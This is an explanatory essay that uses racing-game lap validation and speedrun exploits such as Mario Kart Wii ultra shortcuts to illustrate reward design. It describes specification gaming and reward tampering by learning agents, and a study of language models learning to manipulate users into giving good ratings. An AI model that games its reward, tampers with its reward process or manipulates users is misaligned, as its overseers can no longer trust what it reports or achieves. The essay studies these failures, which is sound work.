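# What lap validation in racing games and speedrunning teaches about reward design

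## What do a lap counter and a reward function have in common?

Lap validation in a racing game means deciding whether a player has really driven a lap. A small part of the program, the validator, checks a few facts about the car, such as where it is and which lines it has crossed, and either counts the lap or rejects it. Reward design is a task in machine learning. A programmer writes a rule, the reward function, that gives a number for what a learning program has just done, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. In both tasks, the programmer wants a certain behavior, such as a car going round the course, but can only write a rule about values in a computer's memory. Players then try very hard to satisfy that rule, and training pushes a learning program to do the same.

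The simplest lap rule adds one lap each time the car crosses the line. Beginners get roughly this advice. In *Racing Game Lap*, a thread on the forum of the game engine Unity, one developer suggests placing a trigger on the track, an invisible region that runs some code whenever an object enters it, and raising the lap counter each time the player's car does so. The developer also warns about players who back up. If a driver crosses the line, reverses over it and drives forward again, the trigger fires on every pass, and the counter climbs while the car stays within a few metres of the start. At three seconds per crossing, a three-lap race that takes three minutes when driven properly is over in nine seconds.

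The code in this example correctly counts crossings, but the programmer meant to count laps. An obvious repair is to add more lines, and another developer in the thread proposes three zones that the car must enter in turn. Atari's *Indy 500* already had a version of this in 1977. According to Atari Compendium's *INDY 500 / RACE*, the car had to cross an invisible start line, an invisible halfway marker and the start line again, in that order. But a car that left the bottom of the screen reappeared at the top, so a player could cross the start line, drive off the bottom edge and come out beside the halfway marker. After crossing the marker, the player could go back the same way and get credit for a lap by driving a very small circle.

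### The same car as a learning agent

Suppose a program drives the car. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, call such a program an agent. Time moves in steps, say one per second. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as the car's position, speed and heading, and perhaps the lines it has already crossed. The agent picks an action, such as full throttle with the wheel to the left, and the game works out the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy to get the agent to collect as much reward as it can. One whole attempt, from the starting grid to the finish or a time limit, is an episode.

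Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 60 adds 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55, to the return.

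Suppose the naive lap rule becomes a reward function that gives 1 whenever the car crosses the line and 0 at every other step. The car starts just past the line, a lap takes 60 seconds and an episode lasts ten minutes. Driving full laps earns a total reward of 10, while shuttling back and forth so that the car crosses the line every three seconds earns 200. Discounting increases the relative advantage of shuttling, because the first reward for driving full laps comes only after a minute. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the return is about 1.2 for full laps and 33 for shuttling. An effective training procedure that ever discovers shuttling is likely to reinforce it.

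Crossing the line is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer wants. Designers need one because they can't feed "a proper lap" into a computer, only coordinates and counters. The proxy works well as long as everyone drives normally, because crossings and laps then match exactly. They stop matching once someone tries to collect crossings rather than complete laps. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes intended rewards, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from observed rewards, which are the numbers the agent actually receives.

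The same problem occurs outside racing games. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. They also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a reward can look sound while the agent is weak.

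### Speedrunning

Racing games have had human searchers of this kind for decades. Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a game, or a section of one, as fast as possible, usually timed from the first necessary button press to the last. Players compare times only within a category, a named set of rules. An "any%" run only has to reach the ending, by any means; a "100%" run requires full completion; and "glitchless" categories ban some or all known programming errors. In a tool-assisted run, or TAS, the author uses an emulator, a program that imitates a console, to advance the game one frame at a time and reload after every mistake. The result is a list of inputs, which TASVideos, a site that publishes such runs, compares to the roll of a player piano. Tool-assisted runs are ranked only against each other, but live players borrow any techniques from them that a human can perform.

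Reward designers can learn from how hard these players search for glitches. The players have a strong incentive. When Hemmingsen (2020) surveyed the practice in *Code is Law*, the three best any% times for *Super Mario Bros.* were within 150 milliseconds of one another, while a single glitch had cut the any% record for *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* from around 53 minutes to 12. Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024), who classified 237 glitches in four Mario games in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, found that glitch hunters reverse-engineer the games, try to recreate isolated reports of odd events, and sometimes just repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. One *Mario Kart Wii* player needed 50 hours and over 3,000 attempts to perform a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) trick reputed to be "humanly impossible" (GamesRadar, *After 50 hours and over 3,000 attempts*). Discoveries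 also spread fast because runners share the glitches they find (*Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, 2025). In June 2008, *Mario Kart Wii* players discovered the first "ultra shortcut", which makes a lap count even though the kart has skipped checkpoints that the designers meant to be compulsory. Vice reports that they broke the record 18 times in one day.

### Loopholes and tampering

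Runners don't consider any of this cheating, though many outsiders do. Hemmingsen explains that runners treat a game's code as its physics, so if a character can pass through a wall, that is how walls work in that world, whatever the programmer intended. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, similarly argues that speedruns break a game's implicit rules, which players merely assume, but not its explicit rules, which are the code as it runs. Runners accept clipping through a wall (passing through something that should be solid) by clever movement, but they consider it cheating to get through the same wall by typing a command into the game's console, or to modify the program.

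Reward designers also need to distinguish loopholes from tampering. A loophole is a way to get credit from a rule without doing what the rule was meant to secure, while tampering interferes with the device that applies the rule. Driving back and forth over the finish line exploits a loophole; editing the save file to enter a better lap time is tampering. Forward and colleagues describe a loophole in *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario can race Koopa the Quick to a flagpole. The race begins when Mario comes near, but if he is in the air, the timer doesn't start until he lands. A player who flies from cannon to cannon and first touches the ground at the flagpole wins in zero seconds. This is a loophole because the timer worked as programmed and the player didn't interfere with it.

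*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction for learning agents. In "reward gaming" the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and in "reward tampering" it interferes with the process that computes the reward. (The paper calls both "reward hacking", a term that others use only for exploiting loopholes.) Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function more exactly. A designer relies on certain conditions, for instance that the agent will leave the reward program's source code alone, and the agent tampers with the reward function when it causes one of those conditions to fail. They also describe a second form of tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function intact but corrupts the information that reaches it. The car would be doing this if it fed the lap counter a false position.

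The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better rule can in principle close a loophole, but no rule helps against a driver who can overwrite its output. In that case, the designer has to protect the device or build an agent that gains nothing by attacking it.

Some cases are borderline. Forward and colleagues describe a 45-second run of *Super Mario World* in which the player SethBling jumps and throws shells with pixel precision on the first level. The objects' positions leave a particular value in the console's memory, and another bug then makes the game skip to the code for the closing credits. Runners accept the run because SethBling did every step with an ordinary controller. But Everitt and colleagues list a similar Mario bug, which lets the player execute arbitrary code, as a partly real example of tampering, because a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

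Runners ask mainly by what route the player acted, while Everitt and colleagues ask what the action changed. The second question is better for a learning agent, because the agent can affect things only through its actions, and would have to use this equivalent of a controller even to rewrite its own reward. But the question doesn't always have a clear answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) classes language models' learned manipulation of users into giving good ratings as gaming, because the model exploits a flaw in the users' feedback without changing their underlying preferences, but concedes that the mathematics would also allow the other description.

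### A verdict at the end, or payment along the way

A lap counter accepts or rejects a lap once it is finished, while a reward function usually gives rewards during the lap, and these shape what the driver learns. This difference limits how far the two can be compared.

Under the naive rule, the three-lap race ends once the validator accepts three crossings, so a fourth is worthless. A reward of 1 per crossing has no limit, so an agent that collects it does best by staying at the line and crossing it repeatedly. Runners face the same problem in games that award points during play. For runs that aim for the highest score, TASVideos bars infinite scoring loops that delay completion.

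A designer could copy the validator and give a reward of 1 for a finished race and 0 for everything else. But an untrained policy drives more or less at random and almost never completes a lap, let alone a race, so the reward is nearly always 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as passing a checkpoint. This is called reward shaping, and it makes learning faster. It can also change which policy is best, as Krakovna and colleagues warn. They cite a boat in the game *CoastRunners* that circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the race. The safe form of shaping assigns every state a number, called its potential, and bases the added reward on how that number changes from step to step.

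Payment along the way also makes loopholes easier to fall into. A player who has half an exploit against a validator has nothing, and may not even know that the other half exists. Forward and colleagues mention a skip in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* that players suspected was possible; years went by before someone performed it by accident, and more years before anyone could reproduce it. An agent that earns reward for each crossing needs no such patience. Its first accidental reverse over the line pays at once, and training makes the actions that led there more likely. (A loophole that takes a long, unpaid preparation may stay about as well hidden from the agent as from the player.)

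The player also knows what a lap is. Hemmingsen treats the wish to subvert the programmers' intentions as central to speedrunning, and nobody can set out to subvert an intention without some idea of what it is. An agent that learns from reward alone can tell a real lap from a false one only by the reward each brings.

Correcting a faulty reward function doesn't remove the habits an agent has already learned from it. In the racing game *Super Sprint*, a player found that repeatedly pressing the start button while crossing the finish line made the game repeat its lap check, and used this to finish a 35-lap set of tracks in 13 laps. The player reported the trick in a forum thread, *Super Sprint Lap Credit Glitches*, and a moderator backed banning it from the existing categories and opened a new one for it. Players could still drive as well as before. A reward designer who finds a similar fault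 halfway through training can correct the rule just as quickly, but the agent may already have spent thousands of episodes learning to hover at the line. The designer then has to train the agent out of the habit or discard the policy and start again.

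## How does a racing game decide that a lap has been driven?

Before a racing game can apply any rule about laps, it has to work out how far round the course the car is. The car's three position coordinates aren't enough, because they can be much the same at the start of a lap and near the end. Track authors therefore store an invisible description of the course alongside the scenery, and the game compares the car's position with it many times a second.

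### Locating the car

Racing games commonly describe a track by its centre line, a curve that runs round the middle of the road. The point on this curve s metres past the start is c(s), and the lap is L metres long. For a car at position p, the game finds the s that minimises the distance |p − c(s)|. Programmers call this projecting the car onto the centre line. The car's lap progress is s/L, so a car whose nearest point is at s = 1,000 on a 4,000-metre course has a progress of 0.25. The distance |p − c(s)| at that point is how far the car has strayed to the side.

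Measuring progress by the nearest point on the course can credit a car with distance it hasn't driven. Suppose the course doubles back, so that the 300-metre mark lies 20 metres from the 900-metre mark. If a car at the 300-metre mark slides 11 metres toward the 900-metre mark, it is now nearer to the second mark, and its measured progress jumps by 600 metres. A common remedy is to search only near the car's last known point on the course.

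Instead of using a centre line, a game can divide the road into regions and check which one contains the car. In University of Chicago's *Track file format*, each region is a convex polygon (one without dents) whose edges are walls, entries or exits, which also fixes the direction of travel. SuperTuxKart, a free kart racing game, combines the two methods. Its *Talk:Theoretical Driveline Model* describes tracks as chains of four-sided regions, or quads. Each quad has one or more successors, so a course can branch, and a kart that leaves the road gets the progress of the closest point on the chain. Sprint Racer's *Custom Track Guide* describes a cruder method, which ranks players by their distance to the next marked checkpoint and ignores the shape of the track. This would rank a car too high if it were on the wrong side of a hairpin, close to the checkpoint in a straight line but a long drive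 from it.

Where a road crosses over itself on a bridge, two parts of the course share the same place on the map, so SuperTuxKart also checks height. It accepts a quad only if the kart is at most 5 units above it or 1 unit below it. Because of this rule, a kart that had crossed the track's two checkpoints and then fallen into the void received credit for a lap, as Anon (2014) reported to the developers in *Problem with lap counting*.

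A developer reproduced the fault and traced it. The track sloped gently downhill toward the finish. Once the falling kart was more than one unit below the quad it had left, the search rejected that quad and took a lower one further along. This repeated as the kart fell, so its recorded position moved down the hill until it reached the first quad past the line, and the game counted a lap.

The developer saw several possible fixes and disliked all of them. Requiring a kart to be on the road when it finishes would break existing tracks whose quads are narrower than the visible road. Allowing two units of depth instead of one would only delay the fault, and dropping the height test would stop the game from placing a kart that was under one quad and to the left of another. In the end, Anon put an extra checkpoint just before the finish line.

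### Checkpoints in order

Racing games usually require a car to cross a series of checkpoints in order, because its location alone doesn't show that it has driven a lap. It could have reached the last part of the track by reversing over the start line. In SuperTuxKart, each checkpoint is a line across the road. The start activates the first checkpoint, each checkpoint activates the next, and the last activates the finish line. Where the route splits, the track's designer gives the checkpoints on both branches the same group name, and crossing either one counts.

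To detect a crossing, a game can compare the car's last two positions. Take a checkpoint with ends a and b, and for a car at p compute, on the flat map,

side(p) = (bₓ − aₓ)(p_y − a_y) − (b_y − a_y)(pₓ − aₓ)

This number is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. If its sign changes between two steps and the car's path meets the line between a and b, the car has crossed the checkpoint, and the order of the signs gives the direction. Checking whether the car is inside a thin strip is less reliable. At 300 km/h and 60 steps per second, a car moves 1.4 metres per step, so it can pass a one-metre strip between two steps.

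If cars have to stay on the road but can turn round freely, and checkpoints count in either direction, the spacing of the checkpoints determines whether a player can shorten a lap by turning back. With a single checkpoint a tenth of the way round, a player can drive to it, turn back and reach the line after a fifth of a lap. With two checkpoints, at 0.1 and 0.9 of a lap, the player can drive to the first, go back over the start line to the second and then drive forward to the line, which comes to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 of a lap. To prevent such savings, every gap between neighbouring checkpoints, counting the finish line as one of them, must be at most half a lap. Checkpoints at one third and two thirds meet this condition.

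On the first stage of *PocketBike Racer*, a 2006 Xbox game sold by Burger King, the only checkpoint lies shortly after the first corner, so it can't show that the player drove the rest of the lap. The other stages do better. On the mansion stage, a skip would save about ten seconds, but it misses a checkpoint, and the lap doesn't count until the player drives all the way round again and passes it. BallisticNG, a hovership racing game, also uses one trigger, called the mid laser. Its *Track Editor* tells track authors to put the laser where every ship is sure to pass, and so never on one branch of a split.

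*Making Tracks*, by SuperTuxKart's developers, recommends at least three checkpoints besides the finish line, but not every track author complied. *Checklines in tracks* (kimden, 2024) reviews nearly all the game's tracks and lists the ones open to major exploits. It warns that one checkpoint is never enough and that two can fail if the track author places them badly.

Choosing the width of a checkpoint is harder. The official guide recommends making it wide enough to catch karts that have left the road. kimden agrees that it should be almost impossible to miss, since nobody should have to drive an extra lap because another player shoved them, but adds that a very wide checkpoint also catches karts taking a shortcut across the grass. A wider checkpoint therefore rejects fewer valid laps but also counts more laps that used a shortcut. kimden suggests changing the track by putting a solid object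 at the end of the checkpoint, so that drivers on the road can't go around the checkpoint and those off the road can't touch it.

### Driving the wrong way

A game can infer the direction of travel from the checkpoints, but only slowly. A player who turns round just before the fifth checkpoint gets no warning until the car is back at the fourth. A quicker test uses the dot product, as a reply in *Racing Game*, a thread on the Unreal Engine forum, explains. Let t be an arrow of length 1 pointing along the track at the nearest point of the centre line, and v the car's velocity. Then

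v · t = |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. A car doing 30 metres per second at 120 degrees to the track has a value of −15, so it is losing 15 metres of progress every second. The reply first suggests using the direction in which the car faces, then notices that this fails for a driver who faces backward and reverses along the course in the right direction. Velocity also copes better with a car that spins while sliding forward.

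A car can still roll backward for a moment after a crash, so the wrong-way test needs a delay. SuperTuxKart keeps a timer for each kart that adds up the time spent going the wrong way, according to SuperTuxKart's *LinearWorld::KartInfo Class Reference*. The game only uses the result to show a message on the player's screen, according to SuperTuxKart's *LinearWorld Class Reference*. It uses checkpoints to reject false laps.

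Tomlinson and Melder describe a more forgiving delay in *An Architecture Overview for AI in Racing Games*, a chapter of the developers' handbook *Game AI Pro*. When a computer-driven car is off the road or facing the wrong way, the program has to detect this and switch the car to a recovery routine. Recovery takes so much time that they advise against starting it on a single reading. In their example, the program updates a score ten times a second, adding 10 points for every metre off the track and 10 for every wheel without grip, and subtracting 20 each time. A car one metre off the track with all four wheels gripping loses points and carries on. A car three metres off with two wheels sliding gains 30 points per update, and after about 1.7 seconds it passes 500, the threshold they suggest for starting recovery in normal driving.

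### Finishing and respawning

Once the checkpoints have activated the finish line, the game can simply add a lap when the car crosses it. Many games also rank the cars by total distance, which is the number of completed laps times the lap length L, plus the car's current distance s along the lap. For this total to be correct, s must return to zero at the same instant as the lap count rises. *Track authoring question* describes rFactor tracks on which s resets at a different spot. If that spot is 50 metres past the finish line of a 5,000-metre course, a car that has just completed its first lap appears to have driven almost 10,000 metres, and 50 metres later its total drops to 5,000.

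Cars that jump from place to place cause similar errors. In the simulator Assetto Corsa, a driver can return to the pits at any moment. *How to get correct driven distance in python apps* describes a car that has completed two laps and 0.20 of a third, and whose pit box is just behind the line, at 0.99 of a lap. When the car jumps to the pits, its total goes from 2.20 to 2.99 laps, so it seems to have driven most of a lap.

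Most arcade racers teleport a car back to the track when it falls off. SuperTuxKart's checkpoints store each kart's previous position, so the game has to clear that position after a rescue. Otherwise, the *CheckManager Class Reference* explains, the straight line from where the kart fell to where it was put back could register as driving through a checkpoint. The respawn point also matters, because a player who falls just short of a compulsory checkpoint and respawns beyond it has not crossed it.

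### Mario Kart Wii

Nintendo's *Mario Kart Wii* (2008) combines all of these parts in one system, which players have reverse-engineered in unusual detail. Its track files store each checkpoint as a line between a left and a right point. Wiimm's *KMP (File Format)*, a guide for custom track builders, explains that the game joins each line to the next to form a quadrilateral region. The points have no height, so each region extends infinitely far up and down, as MKWii TAS Wiki's *Checkpoint* explains. *Checkpoint* adds that the game tests only the centre of the vehicle, so a kart with only its front wheels over the line hasn't crossed it yet.

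Without a height test, a falling kart can't move from region to region as it did in SuperTuxKart, but a checkpoint on a bridge also works underneath it. A player in the thread *Mario Kart Wii glitches* (Stackout, 2013) describes karts on Mario Circuit triggering the finish line by driving under the bridge that carries it.

The region a kart is in, its current checkpoint, determines where the kart returns after a fall and helps determine its place in the race. The game checks only the active regions, which depend on the kart's position relative to key checkpoints, regions that are meant to be compulsory. For example, an invented course might have 20 regions, numbered 0 to 19, where region 0 is the finish line and regions 0, 5, 10 and 15 are key. While the kart is in an ordinary region, such as 7, only the regions from 5 to 10, the nearest key checkpoints on either side, are active. While it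 is in a key region, such as 5, the active regions run from the previous key checkpoint to the next, from 0 to 10.

Suppose the kart leaves the road in region 7, flies across the infield and lands in region 17. That region is inactive, so the current checkpoint doesn't update. The finish line is also inactive, so driving over it does nothing. The player has to go back and pass key checkpoint 10, which activates the road to 15, and then 15, which activates the road to the finish line. None of this affects a player who stays on the course.

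The game also computes a lap progress between 0 and 1, which it updates each time the current checkpoint changes. This number rises along the lap but doesn't accurately measure the share of the distance covered, and an editor of MKWii TAS Wiki has marked the page's explanation of how it corresponds to distance as wrong. Lap counting depends on the number being near 1 just before the line and near 0 just after it.

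A kart normally enters the finish region from the last region, here 19. It can also arrive from another region between the last key checkpoint and the line, here 15 to 18, for instance by leaving the road and coming in from the side. The game treats these two routes differently:

| | Between the finish region and the last region (19) | Between the finish region and regions 15 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
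| Kart enters the finish region | One lap added | One lap added if lap progress falls by more than 0.95 |
| Kart leaves the finish region | One lap removed | One lap removed if lap progress rises by more than 0.95 |

To add a lap, the game also requires that the last key checkpoint it has recorded be the final one on the course, here 15. (It waives this condition if the lap counter is already above the highest lap it has recorded, which doesn't happen in ordinary driving.) The wiki calls the rule for the last region the "last checkpoint" rule and the rule for the other regions the "95%" rule. It puts "reverse" in front of both names when the rules are for adding a lap.

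A kart that backs over the line from region 0 into region 19 loses a lap and regains it when it drives forward again, so a player can't gain laps by driving back and forth. The player doesn't see the loss because, as Wiimm notes, the screen shows the highest lap reached so far. The counter starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the kart first crosses the line after the start, so a three-lap race ends when the counter reaches 4.

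The 95% rule covers karts that miss the last region. Suppose a kart leaves the finish region with a lap progress of 0.01 and enters region 18 at 0.97. The rise of 0.96 is over the 0.95 limit, so the game removes a lap. If the kart enters region 15 at 0.80 instead, the rise is only 0.79 and the game doesn't remove a lap, even though the kart has gone backward over much the same boundary. The ultra shortcut is possible because the game doesn't remove a lap in this second case.

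Under these rules, a kart needs only to pass the final key checkpoint and then the line to complete a lap. The game doesn't check a list of the key checkpoints passed along the way, and relies on inactive regions to keep the kart from reaching the final one early. But while the kart is in the finish region, which is itself a key checkpoint, every region back to the previous key checkpoint is active, including region 15. Nintendo could hardly have avoided this without losing track of a kart that a rival had knocked back over the line. Wiimm advises track builders to put key checkpoints directly before and after the line. With one directly before the line, a kart that backs into it would normally trigger one of the two rules that remove a lap, because so little road separates that checkpoint from the line.

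### Trackmania and Rocket Racing

*Trackmania*, a long-running series in which players build the tracks, has a much simpler rule. The car must pass every checkpoint, in any order, and then the finish. One map on the track-sharing site ManiaExchange has four coloured checkpoints and ten possible routes. Its author wanted to allow all 24 possible orders but struggled to keep the routes similar in time and difficulty. Since 2019, track builders have also been able to link checkpoints into groups so that a car needs to pass only one from each, as eyebo's tutorial *Linked Checkpoints* explains.

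This rule makes the map's author responsible for preventing shortcuts. Any path between checkpoints is legal, even when they are far apart, and on a map without intermediate checkpoints the car only has to reach the finish. According to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a programmer called Yosh trained a racing program on three such maps, and players soon found shortcuts on all of them. The author also has to design the trigger carefully. It is a surface that works from any direction, and Trackmania Wiki's *Creating Waypoints* warns authors not to make it wider than the road. The series' developer, Nadeo, got a trigger wrong in *Trackmania Nations*, where a car could set off the finish from underneath the road.

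Epic Games chose the opposite approach for Rocket Racing, a racing mode in Fortnite. Each checkpoint lists the checkpoints that become active after it, so the permitted routes form a network of one-way links. According to Epic Games' *Using Rocket Racing Checkpoint Devices in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the editor tests this network before anyone drives on it. Every checkpoint must eventually lead to the finish, and no sequence may loop back to an earlier checkpoint without crossing the finish first. These tests catch a track designer's mistakes, such as a route that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 2. They can't establish that the road is the only way from one checkpoint to the next, because that depends on the walls and on what the car can jump over.

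### Keeping cars out of the walls

Checkpoints are much easier to place well if cars can't pass through walls. A physics engine moves a car in small jumps, and the simplest collision test looks for overlap after each jump. If the game tests only a single point of the car, a car that moves 1.4 metres per step can skip a half-metre wall as easily as a thin checkpoint strip. A test of the whole body misses the wall only if the car moves further in one step than its length plus the wall's thickness. For a four-metre car, that means more than 4.5 metres per step, or about 970 km/h at 60 steps per second, but a small, fast object such as a projectile can skip a wall at much lower speeds. Engines can prevent such misses by testing the whole path between the two positions, much as a game tests for a checkpoint crossing, or by dividing each step into smaller ones. Both methods take extra computing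 time, so many games apply them only to fast objects. Thicker walls add no computation at run time but take up more space.

After the engine detects a collision, it must push the car back out, and the direction of the push can create a new problem. In *Polishing cartoon kart physics*, a contributor to SuperTuxKart's forum discusses code that kept the push horizontal so that a collision couldn't lift a kart over a fence. At very high speeds, the code sometimes sent karts spinning or flying into the air, and the developers switched it off.

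Games therefore usually have a second defence, the kill zone, which is an invisible surface or volume that returns any car touching it to the track. The developer who traced the falling-kart fault suggested one to Anon, calling it a rescue plane. A kill zone works however the car left the track, so it also covers faults that nobody has found yet. It doesn't help with a car that clips through a wall and lands on another piece of road.

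### The price of cutting a corner

Cutting a corner is a smaller offence, and SuperTuxKart's developers tell track makers to use checkpoints only against major shortcuts. If every bend had a checkpoint, a driver who ran slightly wide would lose the whole lap. Designers prefer to give small cuts a lesser penalty.

The mildest way to discourage corner cutting is to make the ground beside the road slow. Suppose a corner is 120 metres long by road, and a car takes it at 40 metres per second, or in 3 seconds. The straight line across the grass is 70 metres. If the grass holds the car to 20 metres per second, cutting takes 3.5 seconds and nobody does it on purpose. If the car can manage 25 metres per second, cutting takes 2.8 seconds and everybody does it. The game doesn't have to judge intent, and a driver who leaves the road by mistake loses about as much time as they should. But the designer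 has to get the speed right for every corner, and a car that jumps over the grass isn't slowed at all. Making all grass extremely slow would be safer, but players hate it. kimden asks track authors not to slow karts by 90% off the road and not to put invisible walls everywhere.

Racing simulators can't turn a real circuit's paved run-off areas into mud to slow drivers who cut corners, so they tend to use rules instead. One such rule is a time penalty, which adds a fixed number of seconds and is easy to understand and to apply in a race. Because the penalty is the same at every corner, two seconds is harsh on a driver who gained a tenth of a second but still leaves a driver who saved three seconds by cutting a chicane one second ahead.

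Ordering the driver to slow down until the advantage is gone makes the penalty proportionate to the offence, provided the game can estimate how much time the driver gained. It also puts a slow car in the path of faster ones. Invalidating the lap removes the whole advantage without an estimate, which suits time trials and qualifying, where the driver can try again. In a race, it is too severe a penalty for putting a wheel over the kerb, because the driver would have to drive an extra lap while everyone else finished.

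## How do players get credit for laps they have not driven?

Driving forward over the finish line adds a lap, so every way back over it should remove one. Many false laps come from a route back that doesn't remove a lap. A player can take that route, drive forward over the line again and gain a lap within seconds. The ultra shortcut in *Mario Kart Wii* works this way, and so do lap skips in older games.

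### An ultra shortcut, step by step

The table follows three karts on their first lap of an invented course, with the lap counter at 1. The course's key checkpoints are at lap progress 0 (the finish region), 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and its last ordinary region starts at 0.97. The table omits ordinary regions that don't affect the lap count.

| Drive | Region | Lap progress | Change | Lap count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
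| Full lap | Finish region | 0.00 | | 1 |
| | Key checkpoint | 0.30 | +0.30 | 1 |
| | Key checkpoint | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1 |
| | Final key checkpoint | 0.90 | +0.30 | 1 |
| | Last region | 0.97 | +0.07 | 1 |
| | Finish region | 0.00 | −0.97 | 2 |
| Plain reversal | Finish region | 0.02 | | 1 |
| | Last region | 0.99 | +0.97 | 0 |
| | Finish region | 0.00 | −0.99 | 1 |
| Ultra shortcut | Finish region | 0.02 | | 1 |
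| | Final key checkpoint | 0.90 | +0.88 | 1 |
| | Last region | 0.97 | +0.07 | 1 |
| | Finish region | 0.00 | −0.97 | 2 |

Simply reversing gains nothing, because the kart loses a lap on the way back and regains it on the way forward. In the ultra shortcut, the kart avoids entering the last region from the front. It leaves the finish region at the side, crosses ground that no active checkpoint covers, and lands in the final key checkpoint. Its stored progress is still 0.02 when it arrives at 0.90, so the game registers a single rise of 0.88. This is under the 0.95 limit, so the counter stays at 1.

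The player then gets credit for a lap by driving normally through the last region and over the line, having driven about a tenth of the course.

Players can also adjust the stored value before they jump, as MKWii TAS Wiki explains. Suppose the kart can land only where progress is 0.96. A kart that has just crossed the line has a stored progress of 0.00, so the rise would be 0.96 and the player would lose a lap. But the game updates progress only when the kart enters a region. The player can drive into the next region and then back into the finish region from the front, which stores a higher value, say 0.03. The rise is then 0.93, which is too small to make the player lose a lap.

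The same gap can also leave players a lap short, which they rarely want. A kart that backs into the last region loses a lap, and it doesn't get the lap back if it re-enters the finish region from the side and its progress falls by less than 0.95.

### Forward by 0.88 or back by 0.12?

The game miscounts the jump because its rule largely doesn't account for the course being a closed loop. A kart whose position changes from 0.02 to 0.90 may have moved forward by 0.88 of a lap or backward by 0.12. Outside the last region, Nintendo's rule counts an increase as backward movement only if the increase is greater than 0.95, which corresponds to moving back less than 0.05 of a lap.

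A different rule would always choose the shorter reading. If progress changes by d, the game would treat the movement as

- d, if d lies between −0.5 and 0.5;
- d − 1, if d is above 0.5, and remove a lap;
- d + 1, if d is below −0.5, and add a lap.

This repair is hypothetical and rests on arithmetic with the invented course, not on a test in the game. Under the new rule, the ultra shortcut's first jump counts as −0.12 and takes the counter from 1 to 0. The kart then moves forward by 0.07 and by 0.03, and the second move crosses the line and returns the counter to 1. The three moves total −0.02, which is correct for a kart that started at 0.02 and ended at 0.00. For the full lap, the moves total exactly 1.

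The new rule would be more lenient toward cuts at the end of the lap. Suppose a kart passes the final key checkpoint at 0.90, leaves the road and enters the finish region from the side. Its progress falls by 0.90. The lap doesn't count under Nintendo's rule because the fall is less than 0.95, but it would count under the new rule. The thresholds for adding and removing laps have to match, because keeping 0.95 for adding laps and using 0.5 only for removing them would hurt honest players. If a rival knocked a kart off the road at the line and it landed at 0.90, it would lose a lap and wouldn't regain it by returning the same way.

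The new rule also wouldn't stop every large skip. If the final key checkpoint were at 0.45, a jump there from 0.02 would count as 0.43 forward, and the player could then drive on and complete the lap. To limit this, a track builder would have to put the final key checkpoint well into the second half of the course. Even then, a kart that flew straight across the middle would be hard to classify, because the forward and backward readings would be almost equal and neither would describe what it did. The rule also depends on a progress number that roughly matches distance, which *Mario Kart Wii* doesn't always have, so someone would have to check every course for places where the shorter reading is wrong.

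The same ambiguity would be worse in a reward function. An agent rewarded for each increase in lap progress would receive 0.88 of a lap's reward as soon as it landed, without having to drive back over the line.

### Thirty-one tracks out of 32

Players found the first ultra shortcut long before they understood the rule behind it. According to MKWii TAS Wiki's *Ultra*, a player called Ridley discovered it on 1 June 2008 on the track Grumble Volcano. Karts could drive on a raised rock to the left of the finish line, and a trip around it counted as a lap. Ridley reported a lap of 10 seconds. Within hours, players showed that the trick worked on all three laps, and by the end of the day 18 runs had cut the record from 1:46.052 to 23.512.

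A second ultra followed that month, on Mushroom Gorge. Around August, the modder MrBean35000vr worked out the basics of the checkpoint system, which allowed players to look for ultras on purpose. MrBean35000vr demonstrated one on Wario's Gold Mine using a cheat that raised the kart's speed. MKWii TAS Wiki's *List of ultras* credits John13 with finding a way to do it in live play in January 2009.

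Players have often started by using a cheat to put a kart somewhere it can't normally go and checking whether the game would count a lap from there. If it would, they look for a legitimate way to reach the place. Some routes go years before anyone performs them live. The list dates the Rainbow Road ultra to March 2016, but nobody performed it live until January 2021, according to TechRaptor's *Mario Kart Wii Speedrunner Pulls Off Rainbow Road Ultra Shortcut* (2021).

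By March 2016 players had found ultras on 12 of the game's 32 tracks. They found 19 more between June 2019 and December 2025, leaving only SNES Mario Circuit 3 without a known ultra. The last two were on Delfino Square, on 14 November 2025, and Toad's Factory, on 14 December 2025, more than 17 years after the game came out. For Toad's Factory, Ejay B used hacks to leave the course and showed that a kart outside it could skip the first key checkpoint, while Mikul showed that a kart could leave the course without hacks.

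On 28 of the 31 tracks, the ultra saves time on at least a single lap. The wiki lists a lap of 6.399 seconds with the ultra on Koopa Cape, compared with 40.550 seconds for the best lap without it. On Grumble Volcano, the times are 1.426 and 25.694 seconds. On the other three tracks, skipping the key checkpoints takes longer than passing them. The ultra on DK Mountain, for instance, loses about eight seconds.

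Whether an ultra is worth using also depends on how fast players can drive without it. On GBA Bowser Castle 3, the ultra first saved time in August 2019. Two months later, Monster found a way through a wall that made laps without the ultra faster than laps with it. Improved routes made the ultra worthwhile again in March 2020, a new driving technique reversed that in June 2022, and the ultra has been faster again since March 2023.

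### Errors of direction, position and counting

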